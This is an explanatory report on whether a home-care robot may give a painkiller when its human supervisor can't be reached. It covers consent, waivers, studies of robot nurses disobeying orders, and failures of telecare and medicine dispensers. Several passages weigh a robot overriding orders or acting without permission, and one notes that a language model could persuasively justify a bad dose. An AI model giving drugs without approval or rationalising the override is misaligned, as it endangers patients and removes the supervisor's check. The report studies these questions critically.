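A diagnosis of dementia therefore doesn't settle whether a patient can consent. The same patient may be able to decide on paracetamol for a familiar ache but not on a second dose of morphine. Memory loss is a particular problem because a patient who understands what a painkiller does may still forget having taken one.

Severe pain can make it hard to think about anything except relief. But it can't automatically invalidate consent, or surgeons could never accept the agreement of a conscious patient in agony. An earlier dose of morphine may also have impaired the thinking of a patient who asks for more.

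| Kind of consent | What pain may do | What dementia may do |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Make the patient willing to accept almost any risk | Leave the patient willing but unable to understand or remember the facts |
| Apparent | Make a reach for comfort look like a reach for the tablet | Make a habit look like agreement |
| Presumed | Strengthen the case for relief, but not for a particular drug | Make the patient's earlier wishes the best evidence available |

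A robot could ask the patient what the tablet is for, when they last had one and what might go wrong if they took too many. A confused answer would be a good reason to hold off, but a clear answer is a weaker reason to go ahead, especially if the patient is repeating what the robot has just told them.

### Whether the robot can presume permission

Rob might try to apply presumed consent to the supervisor, reasoning that the nurse has approved this tablet on every previous bad morning and would surely approve it today, so the robot may act as if she had.

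The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to hypothetical consent in general, calling it "no consent at all". Simons thinks this goes too far. He borrows a test from another philosopher, David Enoch, who suggests asking why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent would serve the same purpose. Hypothetical consent largely serves that purpose for the unconscious patient, because consent lets people control what happens to their bodies, and treating them as they would have wished respects that control as far as anyone can.

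The main purpose of asking permission is to let a second person catch what the robot has missed. A robot that predicts the nurse's answer instead of asking her skips that check, however often she has approved the tablet before. Written instructions from a clinician on when the robot may act are different, because the clinician has made a real decision in advance.

### Whether a patient may waive the rule

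The permission rule exists largely to protect the patient, so a patient with a clear mind might tell Rob that they don't want to be protected and would like the tablet.

Simons's account of consent supports them. He describes consent as a person's power to permit what would otherwise violate their rights or breach a duty owed to them. For example, someone who agrees to arm-wrestle can't complain that the opponent bent their arm. If Rob's duty to check with the supervisor is owed to the patient, the patient can presumably release Rob from it. Adults with capacity take larger risks with their health, and are allowed to refuse treatment that would save their lives.

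The rule is also arguably unfair. A neighbour with the same prescription and the same pain, who can walk to the bathroom cabinet, can take two tablets without asking anybody. Rob's patient loses that choice and has to wait for a nurse only because they can't get out of bed, which has nothing to do with their judgement.

One objection is that Rob owes this duty to others as well as the patient. The nurse has agreed to answer for what Rob gives, and the public has an interest in who handles morphine. The patient can't release Rob from what it owes to them. Sarathy and colleagues mention a similar limit in criminal law. In Massachusetts, the victim's consent is no defence to a charge of assault and battery with a dangerous weapon.

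The patient's consent removes one objection to giving a dose, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply it. Even a patient who has the right to refuse every drug can't demand one that the doctor hasn't prescribed.

Simons argues that people can consent without understanding the legal effect, as when a football player wrongly believes that he can sue over an ordinary tackle. Similarly, Rob's patient doesn't need to understand the robot's rules, but does need to know the relevant facts, above all that nobody has checked this dose. The robot would have to tell the patient this before accepting a waiver.

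The hardest objection to letting patients waive the rule against unchecked doses is that the rule matters most when they are desperate for relief. If a desperate patient can set it aside by asking, it doesn't protect the people who need it most. This objection is much stronger for morphine than for paracetamol. It also suggests that patients would do better to choose in advance, when they are calm, as part of a standing order.

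The waiver seems sound for a patient with capacity who asks for paracetamol within the prescribed limits, if the record of doses is complete. The main risk falls on the person who accepts it. For extra morphine the argument is weak, because the drug may be affecting the patient's decision and that decision also affects other people. Even a sound waiver shows only that Rob wouldn't wrong the patient by giving the tablet. Rob would still lack permission, so the people who wrote the rule have to decide whether a waiver counts as permission.

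### Experiments on forced medication

Psychologists have studied robots that disobey orders about medicine, but mostly in cases where the patient refuses it. For *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues first interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, of nine homes for older people in southern Finland. Each heard a story in which a robot nurse forces medicine on an unwilling patient.

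Most interviewees reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened. Some were so troubled by this that they forgot about the robot. Those who could still do most things for themselves felt more threatened than those who needed the most care. When the interviewer asked how they would feel about a human nurse, some found a human worse, because a human would be acting knowingly. Others thought a human could at least explain the decision or, as a 73-year-old woman pointed out, ask the doctor what the order meant. Two thirds blamed the doctor or the programmer for the forced medication, and the residents insisted that the robot was not responsible.

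For the experiments, the team wrote several versions of the story, which is set in 2035. The nurse, Lena, is either a woman or a robot. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician says the patient must take it, but Lena's experience or database indicates that it isn't essential. Lena either obeys and forces the patient to take it, or disobeys and doesn't. Each participant read one version and rated Lena's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was morally right.

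| Participants | What else varied | Robot's rating for forcing the medicine, compared with the human's |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 points lower |
| 981 people online | Whether Lena was competent | 0.58 lower if competent, 0.68 lower if not |
| 267 library visitors in Helsinki | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 lower if the patient lived, 0.70 lower if not |
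| 500 people online | Whether the physician was a human or an AI | Lower with either physician |

These analyses cover 1,883 people, although the abstract gives a total of 2,150. On average, participants preferred a nurse who disobeyed orders and respected the patient's refusal. When the nurse did so, the robot and the human generally received similar ratings. The robot was rated lower than the human mainly when it forced the medicine on the patient.

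The last experiment, on the chain of command, tested whether people object more when no human is involved in the order. They didn't judge the robot's use of force more harshly when the order came from an AI. But they were more willing to approve of disobedience when the physician was an AI, and most willing when the nurse who disobeyed was also a robot. If a company used an AI as the supervisor so that the robot could always reach one, people might give the AI's decisions less weight than a nurse's.

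In the competence experiment, people rated an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points higher for obeying than for disobeying, presumably because they didn't trust her to depart from orders. They made no such exception for an incompetent robot. A designer would surely want the opposite, since a robot that often makes mistakes has more need of a rule against acting on its own judgement.

Researchers in Portugal set the story in the patient's home and removed the use of force. Their 524 participants, mostly Brazilian or Portuguese, each read one of eight versions. The patient, who has a physical illness but no cognitive problems, refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena, who is again either a woman or a robot, explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then either accepts the refusal or says that the patient will have to take the medicine.

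| Rating from 1 to 7 | Lena accepts the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Accepting the refusal made Lena seem much warmer but slightly less competent and trustworthy. The difference in trust appeared only when she had explained the benefits, where she scored 5.54 if she insisted and 5.01 if she accepted. People seem to admire a carer who respects a refusal but to trust one who puts health first slightly more. A company that tuned its robot only to win patients' trust could therefore end up with one that pressures them.

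Participants in this experiment found the robot no less acceptable than the human, even when it insisted, possibly because it only spoke, whereas the Finnish robot physically forced the patient. They held the robot less responsible for the decision than the human (3.30 against 4.44). Only about one in nine participants had ever needed care at home, so the Finnish interviews are better evidence of how the people most affected would feel.

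### Disobeying by withholding and disobeying by giving

These results may seem to support Rob giving the painkiller. People approve of a robot that sides with the patient against an order, and Rob would likewise be disobeying to give the patient what they want.

But Lena disobeys by leaving the patient alone, while Rob would disobey by giving a drug. A nurse can give a withheld tablet an hour later, but nobody can easily take back one the patient has swallowed. The patient's wishes are also less decisive in Rob's case, because a request isn't enough to make a dose safe, whereas a refusal by a patient with capacity is enough to make forced medication wrong. Lena's disobedience carries much less risk because the medicine in her story is dispensable, and Rob's would carry none because the drug in his is harmless.

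Another difference is that Lena's physician has considered the patient and given an order, while Rob's supervisor has decided nothing. Rob would be breaking a general rule without overruling anyone's judgement about this patient. That might make people more lenient, but it might also worry them more, because only the robot would have thought about the dose.

The experiments also don't show whether people dislike robots using force or giving people drugs on their own initiative. Lena always uses force when she obeys and never when she disobeys. People should accept Rob's tablet if they mainly object to force, but not if they mainly object to a machine deciding what goes into someone's body. Malle later found that people blamed a military robot less than a human pilot for disobeying an order to launch a missile, but that robot also disobeyed by not acting.

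A direct test would describe a patient who asks for a painkiller. Different participants would read that the supervisor approved, refused or never answered, and that a nurse or a robot then gave the drug or withheld it. Comparing the refusal with the silence would show whether people treat an unanswered call as a "no". Another version, in which the drug could do harm, would show how much the results depend on its safety. Even clear results would only show which decisions people find acceptable, and people may accept a decision that is dangerous.

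### What the robot should tell the patient and the supervisor

Whether Rob gives the tablet or withholds it, the robot has to explain its decision to a patient in pain and to a supervisor who did not see what happened. Research on how robots decline requests offers some help with the explanation to the patient.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, showed 97 people videos in which a man or woman asks a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The robot answers "I cannot do that", and either stops there or adds that the act would be wrong, that it would probably fail, or both. Of 291 choices, 132 favoured the moral reason alone, 126 favoured both reasons, 13 favoured the likelihood of failure alone, and 20 favoured no explanation.

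If Rob says only "I can't", the patient could think that the gripper is broken. Rob should name the rule and mention the failed call, which in this case is part of the reason, so that the patient knows the answer may change. But Rob shouldn't copy the moral tone of the videos. The patient has asked for nothing wrong, and it is insulting to tell someone in agony that their request "would be wrong".

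How a robot refuses also matters. In Mott, Smith and colleagues' *We Don't Ask Such Things*, 200 people watched a robot respond to a teammate's improper requests, such as a request to help him cheat. Its replies were either blunt, formal with an apology, chummy, or so indirect that they barely refused. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the blunt and formal replies most effective, at 5.17 and 5.13, and the indirect ones least effective, at 4.05. They also rated the formal replies most appropriate, at 6.14. This suggests that Rob could say something like "I'm sorry. I'm not allowed to give you this tablet until a nurse approves it, and I can't reach her." Plain wording matters even more for a patient who is confused or hard of hearing.

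The robot should then offer something it can do. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) recommends giving a reason and an alternative. The idea comes from guide dogs, which learn to disobey unsafe commands. In the paper's example, a resident called Mohammed, who has breathing problems, asks a robot for a bag that may contain cigarettes. The robot declines and suggests chewing gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the robot might be wrong about the bag, which could hold a phone, and that Mohammed may care more about smoking than about his health. Rob could make a similar mistake by treating a request for more painkillers as confusion when the pain is worse, so it should ask the patient about the request before explaining a refusal.

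| | What to tell the patient | What to tell the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The robot withholds the medicine | The rule, the failed call, when it will try again, and what relief it can offer now | What the patient asked for and when, how the pain has changed, whom it called, and what else it tried |
| The robot gives it without permission | Before the dose: that nobody has checked it, what the risks are, and that the robot will report it | The drug, dose and time, that there was no permission, what the patient said, the reason for acting, and how the patient has been since |

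Honesty is one reason to tell the patient about the report. Some participants in the study by Mott and colleagues wanted to know whether the robot passed on what it heard, particularly to supervisors. A patient who expects secrecy and later learns of a report may stop telling the robot about pain, or about tablets taken from the bathroom cabinet.

A robot explaining an override should say why it judged it better to act. Hanson and colleagues cite an experiment by Malle and Elizabeth Phillips in which robots faced moral dilemmas. People kept more trust in the robots, and blamed them less, when the robots justified their choices with moral principles than when they correctly described only the causes. People are therefore likely to respond better to "the patient was in severe pain and the dose was within the prescribed limit" than to "the pain score passed the threshold".

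A good justification can also make a bad decision look sound. A robot with a modern language model could defend giving the tablet as persuasively as withholding it. The supervisor should therefore get the times, doses and failed calls from the robot's log, separately from its reasons. In its report, the robot must also not suggest that the patient's consent amounted to permission, or that the nurse would have agreed.

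The robot also needs to report quickly. In Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated home, a remote care worker reviews the robot's records several times a week. That may be often enough for a missed vitamin, but after an unapproved dose of paracetamol, the next dose could be due in four hours. The robot has to keep trying to deliver its report, and until it succeeds, it should tell anyone else who may give the patient medicine. This can conflict with privacy, which Paster and colleagues list among the reasons for saying less. Unlike a visiting cleaner, a daughter who brings tablets needs to know which painkillers the patient has already taken.

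## How calls for human help fail

A robot's rules can cover what it does when nobody answers, but a call for help can also fail after somebody answers, for instance if a nurse makes the right decision an hour too late. Hsu and colleagues, who sort banks' AI agents by how independently the agents work, write that when an agent asks a person for help, the risk lies in the handover to that person. Rob's handover has seven steps.

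### The seven steps of escalation

| Step | How it could fail for Rob |
|---|---|
| 1. Detect the need | The patient is in pain but lies still, and the robot's camera picks up a calm face |
| 2. Send the call | The router has lost power |
| 3. Reach a person | The nurse's phone is off |
| 4. Get an acknowledgement | The message arrives on the phone, but nobody opens it |
| 5. Convey the facts | The robot reports the pain but leaves out the tablet the patient took at six |
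| 6. Receive a decision from someone entitled to make it | An operator answers who can't approve a dose |
| 7. Carry it out in time | The nurse approves the tablet three hours after the patient asked for it |

A call for help succeeds only if all seven steps work. If each step works 98% of the time and the steps fail independently, about 87% of calls succeed (0.98⁷) and roughly one in eight fails. High reliability in one step, such as network uptime, is therefore weak evidence that the patient will get help.

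If the first step fails, the robot makes no call. If the second, third or fourth step fails, the robot gets no answer. If the fifth or sixth fails, the robot usually gets an answer from someone who lacks the facts or the authority to decide. If only the last step fails, the answer comes too late.

Rob can probably detect that its own router is dead, but if a nurse doesn't answer, it can't easily tell whether the phone is off or the nurse is asleep or busy with another patient.

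### When nobody answers

In January 2026, a resident of a care home in Espoo, Finland, died in their room after raising the alarm 11 times in an hour with a safety bracelet. Attendo (2026), the company that runs the home, reported that none of the alarms got through because both phones that should have received them were off. The cause of death is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a prompt answer would have saved the resident.

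The home had a history of such problems. Demokraatti's *Poliisi aloittaa tutkinnan Attendon hoivakodin kuolemantapauksesta* (2026) reports that the local authority had put it under supervision the year before, partly because of faults in the nurse-call system and poor care with medicines and pain. The authority ended the supervision after the home improved and fixed the call system. MTV Uutiset's *IL*, which draws on documents obtained by the newspaper Iltalehti, reports an earlier failure at the home, discovered in March 2025, in which night-time alarms had not reached the nurses for more than a year. The night staff had not logged in properly to a new alarm system. Attendo responded with extra training and a month of closer checks by the manager.

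The alarms stayed in the system, unacknowledged, for that whole year. Anyone reading a list of unacknowledged alarms each morning would presumably have found the fault within days. A company that supplied Rob could check the robot's unanswered requests each morning in the same way, including those where the patient came to no harm.

The 11 alarms also show that repeating a call may not make an answer much more likely. If each alarm had had an independent 80% chance of being answered, all 11 would fail about once in 49 million times. They failed together because a phone that is off at the first alarm is probably still off at the eleventh. Enfield Council's *Digital switchover glossary of terms* explains that telecare alarms, the pendants and buttons that connect older people to a call centre, normally redial if they can't connect. Redialling helps if the line is busy or drops out for a moment,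 but not if somebody has left the phone switched off.

Many calls for help in Britain have failed at the second step, sending the call. The UK has about two million telecare users, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025). Most of their devices were built for analogue landlines, which phone companies are replacing with internet-based lines by the end of January 2027.

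Ofcom (2025), the communications regulator, fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for handling this change badly. Between August 2022 and December 2023, the company failed to identify many of its telecare customers. It also disconnected telecare customers who did not engage with the switch, although it knew the risks. This put thousands of people at risk of harm, because their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre while they were disconnected. If a frail customer doesn't reply to letters, that is surely a reason to visit them before disconnecting the line. Ofcom also found weaknesses at BT. Telecompaper's *Ofcom secures telecare customer commitments from BT* mentions the risk that BT's staff would make mistakes when checking whether a customer had an alarm.

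The Department of Health and Social Care acknowledges serious incidents, including a small number of deaths, in which telecare devices did not work properly after the digital switchover. It is less clear whether the failures caused the deaths. When two such deaths became public in 2023, the government had no information on whether the failed alarms had contributed significantly, according to Digital Health's *Digital Switchover paused after personal alarms failed*. Both customers were thought to have underlying health conditions, and Virgin Media O2 said it had no reason to believe that the switchover played any part.

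*Closing the Gaps*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, cites estimates of how many calls fail when old alarms are used on new lines: 2.3% to 3.4% according to the telecare trade body, 5% according to a consultancy, and up to 11.5% in specific cases. None of these comes with a figure for the same alarms on the old lines, so they don't measure how much the switch increased failures. But at 5%, one call in 20 fails before anyone has a chance to respond.

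### Answers from people who can't decide

Sylvia Pollitt, an older tenant in Greater Manchester, reported a problem with her boiler. Her housing association's gas contractor couldn't reach her and closed the job. She was found in December 2022, and the post-mortem showed she had died from complications of hypothermia, along with bleeding in the stomach and gut. Inside Housing's *L&Q issued with action to prevent future deaths after resident died* describes the report of the coroner, Alison Mutch, who found that the contractor should have escalated the case. The association could then have checked on her welfare and decided what to do next.

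The contractor was competent to repair a boiler, but it should not have been the one to decide that a silent tenant needed no further attention. The landlord, L&Q, also had no audit to check whether the contractor often closed jobs this way. L&Q now tracks every job, and its process stops contractors from cancelling one without L&Q's approval.

A similar rule would suit Rob. An operator who can't approve medicines should not be able to close the robot's request, though the patient should be able to withdraw it. If the patient does withdraw it, the robot should keep watching them, since they may have given up asking because nobody came.

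An operator who relays a call for help can also get the facts wrong. The National Fire Chiefs Council says in its *Technology Enabled Care Policy Position Statement* that telecare operators have given emergency services insufficient or inaccurate information. It lists this among several faults, including badly designed systems and incorrect installation, that coroners have linked to deaths in fires over the past twenty years. For a medicine, the crucial fact may be a single number, such as the time of the last dose. Rob could reduce the risk by sending a short written summary directly to the nurse, so that the operator doesn't have to relay it from memory.

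An operator who answers the call but has no authority to decide about the medicine may still be able to ring the nurse on another line, send a carer to the house or call an ambulance. Rob's software should therefore record that somebody knows about the patient, even while it waits for a decision about the medicine.

### Answers that come too late

Finland's Deputy-Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, investigated the death of a client aged over 80 who fell at home and sent several alarms from a wrist device. The contract promised a visit within 60 minutes. The care workers arrived almost two hours after the first alarm, and by then the client was dead. The police attributed the death to disease, so the delay may not have caused it. Sakslin still thought the long wait was clearly enough in itself to have made the client anxious.

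The Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Deputy-Ombudsman criticises serious shortcomings in the care alarm service* gives two reasons why the response went wrong. Staff did not clearly understand what to do when the alarm service and its back-up were both congested. Nobody called an ambulance until the care workers reached the client, although the guidelines required an emergency call as soon as the alarms pointed to an emergency.

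Sakslin then examined the alarm services of Helsinki and of all Finland's wellbeing services counties, the regional bodies that organise health and social care. The Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Serious shortcomings in safety assistance services* (2026) reports that some counties had never set a response time or did not monitor it. Without a response time, a county can't tell which responses are late. Some counties also had no concrete plan for when a visit was impossible. Sakslin concluded that similar cases remained a real risk in several counties.

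In British telecare, the trade body's standard for its members, *The End-to-End Resilience of Technology Enabled Care Solutions* (Sadler, 2023), requires an emergency alarm to appear in front of an operator within 20 seconds. This limit covers only the transmission of the alarm, so a service could meet it every time and still leave a patient waiting two hours for a visit.

*Call for ambulance delay action after deaths of women who waited hours* (Newton, 2026) draws on coroner's reports to describe two deaths in north Wales that involved much longer delays. Janet Nixon, 67, fell at home in October 2025. Somebody rang 999 at around midday and was told that no ambulance was free and that one might come in three hours. More calls followed at around 9pm and 4am. Help arrived at 5.15am, more than 17 hours after the first call, and she died of her injuries eight days later. Dorothy Evans, 88, fell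 in a care home on New Year's Eve. An ambulance arrived about 24 hours after the emergency call on 3 January, and she died on 9 January. The coroner, John Gittins, warned of further deaths unless something changed.

In these cases the callers reached people responsible for sending help, but no ambulance was available. A robot that marked the task complete when the emergency operator answered would have recorded Mrs Nixon's first call as a success.

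Rob should compare how long help will take with how long the patient can wait. If the operator estimates three hours and the patient needs help within one hour, the escalation has already failed, and Rob should look for other help immediately. Rob should also be wary of the estimate, since the one in Mrs Nixon's case was wrong by 14 hours. How long a patient can wait depends on the illness and the medicine, so a clinician would need to set the deadline.

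### Why more contacts can't remove a shared failure

The obvious way to reduce unanswered calls is to add more contacts. Suppose Rob can call a nurse, a second nurse and the patient's daughter, and each answers 80% of the time. If each misses calls independently of the others, the chance that nobody answers is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. With one request a day, that is about three unanswered requests a year.

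But all three calls leave the house over the same network. If it is down 1% of the time, every call fails during that 1%. For the other 99%, the old calculation holds:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.008 = 0.0179

Rob now gets no answer to about 1.8% of its requests, or between six and seven a year. The network causes more than half of these failures, even though it works 99% of the time and each contact answers only 80% of the time.

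| Contacts | Nobody answers, perfect network | Nobody answers, network down 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.96% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.79% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 1.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1.00% |

If the network is down for a share *c* of the time and each of *n* contacts answers with probability *a*, the chance that nobody answers is *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)ⁿ. Adding contacts shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change *c*, because no contact can be reached while the network is down.

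Adding a second network helps much more than adding contacts. If Rob also has a mobile connection that is down 1% of the time, independently of the first, both are down only 0.01% of the time. With three contacts, the chance of no answer falls to about 0.81%. No number of extra contacts could bring it that low over the single line. Sadler asks telecare suppliers for this kind of design, with different communication routes and an automatic switch between them. Under the standard, they should also avoid single points of failure (components whose breakdown stops the whole system) and identify any that remain.

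Even with two routes, a single power cut may block every call, because it may stop the home's router and, if it lasts, the nearest mobile mast. The Department of Health and Social Care notes that digital alarms depend on the communication networks continuing to run through a power cut. Among the 527 people in a July 2025 Which? survey who had moved to a digital landline, power cuts were the most common problem, at 11%, followed by broadband outages at 9%. A battery in Rob would keep the robot running, but it could not call anyone while both routes were down.

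The contacts can also become unreachable at the same time. Väänänen and Toivio (2026) reported in *Vaaratiedotetesti pimensi tunneiksi 77-vuotiaan naisen Doro-puhelimen* that a November 2026 test of Finland's public warning system disabled a 77-year-old woman's phone for hours, and that at least one operator, Telia, had heard from other customers with problems. If all of Rob's contacts carried a phone with the same fault, one message could make them all unreachable.

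Sleep is a more ordinary reason that all three contacts might miss a call, even when the network is working. Suppose each contact answers 95% of calls during the 16 daytime hours and 50% during the eight nighttime hours. The average is still 80%, but the chance that all three miss a call is 0.0125% by day and 12.5% by night. Over 24 hours that averages about 4.2%, five times the original 0.8%. Rob's patient asks for help after a very bad night, when the whole-day average is much too optimistic. A family setting up the robot would do better to find one contact who is paid to be awake at 4am than to add two more relatives.

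The 1% in the example would mean nearly 88 hours of downtime a year. Sadler's standard allows an emergency service with 10,000 users only 48 hours, or 0.55%, counting everything from the equipment in the home to the monitoring centre, and no single interruption may last more than an hour. At 0.55%, Rob's three contacts leave about 1.3% of requests unanswered.

Medication reminders, however, fall into a less urgent category, which allows 72 hours without a connection a year and up to four hours at a stretch. If a company classed Rob as a reminder service, it could leave a patient in agony without a connection for four hours and still comply. The standard also includes possible exemptions for national failures of communications or cloud services, so those hours may not count against the supplier even though the patient is still cut off. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Digital telecare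 commissioning guidelines* (2026), written for buyers of these services in social care, now also cover resilience and access to performance data. Buyers should ask for figures that include the exempt hours.

### What dispensing machines do when a dose is missed

Medicine dispensers already work in many homes without a nurse present, and their makers have had to decide what happens when a person doesn't respond. The Finnish company Evondos makes a tabletop machine that holds two weeks of medicine. A pharmacy packs the tablets in sachets, one for each time of day, and the machine releases each sachet on schedule with spoken instructions, sounds and lights. If the client doesn't take it after several reminders, the machine locks, and only the home-care staff can open it. An Evondos app alerts carers when a client misses a dose and lets them send a text message to the machine's display.

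The Medido, a smaller dispenser from the same company, releases a missed pouch at the next scheduled dose instead of keeping it locked away. Evondos' *Medido Client leaflet* explains that the pouch comes out still sealed and that the client should ask a healthcare provider whether to take it. A client who is going out can release the next pouch early, without a professional's advice, by holding down a button for about five seconds, and can repeat this to take several along.

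Both machines leave the decision about a late dose to people. This is sensible for most scheduled tablets, because two doses close together could do harm. The Medido offers less protection against this, since a forgetful client who receives the missed pouch along with the next one might open both. Waiting for advice works less well for time-critical medicines. Rob's question doesn't arise with either machine, because both release medicines at set times and don't assess whether a patient in pain needs one now.

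If the connection drops, a dispenser of this kind can in principle carry on with a stored schedule, since the sachets are already inside it, but it can't send an alert about a missed dose. It can't report the lost connection either, so somebody at the other end has to notice the silence. Sadler's standard requires digital systems to check each of their parts at least once a minute. If Rob sent the supervisor's office a brief signal every minute, the office could ring the daughter after five minutes of silence, perhaps before the patient needed anything.

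An alert can also get lost when the connection is fine. Evondos' *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (August 2019) warned of a fault in the software that passes alarms along a list of contacts. If an administrator added a contact without an email address, the system texted only the first person on the list. For someone with three contacts who each independently answered 80% of the time, the fault would have raised the chance of no answer from 0.8% to 20%. As a stopgap, the company filled the empty email fields with dummy addresses, and it promised a proper fix by the end of September.

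Such a fault can stay hidden for a long time because clients rarely miss a dose. HSN's *Medication dispensers in home healthcare have proven their value* describes 75 dispensers in an Icelandic health service, which together release about 186 sachets a day. Clients take more than 99.5% of their doses, so fewer than one sachet a day goes untaken across the group, and the average client would miss one about every 80 days at most. A broken contact list could therefore go unnoticed for months, until the first real alarm, unless staff sent a test alarm to every name on it.

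The adherence figure is impressive, but it presumably counts sachets that clients took from the machine. A dispenser has no obvious way to detect whether the client then swallowed the tablets. If the client didn't, the call for help fails at the first step, because nobody raises an alarm about a dose recorded as taken.

### The Finnish trial of dispensing robots

The best evidence on what these machines do for staff comes from a controlled trial in eastern Finland in 2021. *Effect of robot for medication management on home care professionals' use of working time* (Kajander-Unkuri, Vaismoradi and colleagues, 2023) compared 64 home-care clients who received an Evondos robot with 46 who did not. The clients' average age was 79. Staff recorded the minutes they spent on medicines at each visit over five weekdays before the robot arrived, and again one and two months later.

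| Visits involving medicines in five weekdays | Before | After 1 month | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 clients with the robot | 878 | 93 | 66 |
| 46 clients without it | 670 | 668 | 668 |

Visits to the clients with robots fell by 92%, while visits to the other group hardly changed. Staff time on medicines, adjusted for the number of visits a day, fell from 54.2 minutes to 34.9. The unadjusted average rose from 6.5 minutes to 16.7 because staff now had to load the machine and teach people to use it. Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues label that average as minutes per client over the five days, but it makes more sense as minutes per visit, because otherwise staff would have spent less than half a minute on medicines at each original visit. If it is per visit, total staff time fell by about four-fifths.

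This is strong evidence that the robot replaces visits, even though the trial was not randomised and the two groups lived in different areas. The evidence on safety is much weaker. The trial did not measure medication errors or whether clients took their medicines, and the report leaves both to future research. According to the report, nobody reported any harm, but two months with 64 clients is not enough to detect rare accidents. The report's suggestion that the robot could reduce errors and hospital readmissions goes beyond the data.

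The time forms also covered only home visits from Monday to Friday. If a nurse spent 20 minutes on the phone about a missed dose, or drove out on a Sunday to unlock a machine, the time saved was less than reported. The trial did not record how often the machines raised an alarm, how quickly staff responded, or how many alarms nobody answered.

Staff offered the robot only to people who took regular tablets and could use it on their own. They left out people with poor eyesight or memory disorders, so a patient with dementia would not have qualified. Rob's patient, who is largely immobile, might well not have qualified either.

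The fall in visits also makes a failed alarm more serious. Before the robot, each client had nearly three medicine visits a weekday, so a nurse would have arrived within hours even if an alarm had failed. Two months later, each client had about one medicine visit in the whole working week. A client whose alarm failed on a Monday evening might then wait days for the next visit.

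## The harm of waiting compared with the harm of a wrong dose

A robot that gives no medicine while its calls go unanswered can still put the patient at risk, because the patient's condition may worsen during the wait. NHS England (2014) counts both omitted and wrong doses as medication errors. Rob's painkiller has no scheduled time, so the records might never show an omission, however long the patient waited.

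### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. They would blame someone who poisons a stranger much more than someone who doesn't give money that would have saved a stranger's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject this distinction, while almost all their opponents accept it. If the distinction applies to Rob, the robot has a reason to wait, because Rob would have caused any overdose, whereas the illness causes the pain.

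The philosopher Warren Quinn defended the distinction between doing and allowing harm by arguing that people's bodies belong to them, so others may not harm one person just because the total result would be better. This argument is strong against forcing medicine on someone, but weaker against handing a tablet to a patient who has asked for it and knows that nobody has checked it. Even so, a patient who agrees to take a tablet has not agreed to an overdose.

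A carer can't easily rely on the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. If a baby starves, its parents can't excuse themselves by blaming hunger, because feeding the baby was their job. English criminal law generally punishes a failure to act only where the person had a duty to act, and people who take on the care of someone helpless usually have one. Elliott (2010), in *Liability for Manslaughter by Omission*, would drop the separate test of a duty to act for manslaughter, partly because harm by omission isn't automatically less blameworthy than harm by an act.

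*The Moral Distinction Between Killing and Letting Die in Medical Cases* (Asscher, 2008) argues that the distinction holds in some medical cases and not in others. It looks weak in Rob's case, because the patient's family and nurses may visit less with Rob there. If the tablets are in a locked drawer that only Rob can open, Rob is also keeping the patient from their own medicine, which is closer to obstruction than to standing by.

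None of this shows that Rob should act. A duty of care makes the harm of waiting part of the carer's responsibility, but it also includes a duty not to poison the patient. The carer still has to compare how bad and how likely each harm is.

### Late and missed doses

Even in hospitals, patients often wait a long time for time-critical medicines. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Time Critical Medication QIP 2025* (2026) covers 18,067 patients on levodopa, insulin or both who came to 122 British emergency departments in 2025. Of the doses it assessed for timeliness, patients received only 34% within 30 minutes of the expected time (38% for levodopa and 27% for insulin). Of the doses that staff were supposed to give, 40% came more than six hours late or not at all.

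Patients who took their own medicines had an average delay of 37 minutes, compared with 185 minutes for all patients, and took 78% of their levodopa doses on time. They were presumably less ill than the others, which would explain some of the gap. But the figures suggest that taking control of medicines away from patients can cause delays, and a home takes that control away when it puts Rob in charge of the tablets.

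The emergency departments recorded delays but not the harm that followed. *Medication not given*, by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes what happened to one patient, a man of 85 with Parkinson's disease who went to an emergency department with back pain after a fall. He stayed for 52 hours, 44 of them in a corridor. He missed seven of the 18 doses of Parkinson's medicine he was due and got three others late. His symptoms then worsened on a ward, and he lost the ability to swallow, which made it harder to take the tablets that might have helped. He died four weeks after reaching the ward. The death certificate lists a severe chest infection, Parkinson's and frailty, so the missed doses may have contributed, but we can't tell how much from one case.

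Insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, but too little can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. HSSIB's *Insulin* cites estimates that in 2017, 9,600 people in hospital needed rescue from a coma after low blood sugar and 2,200 developed ketoacidosis because they got too little insulin. Diabetes UK's *National Diabetes Inpatient Safety Audit* (2023) reports 4,255 rescues from low blood sugar and 1,060 cases of ketoacidosis between May 2018 and October 2021, a similar ratio.

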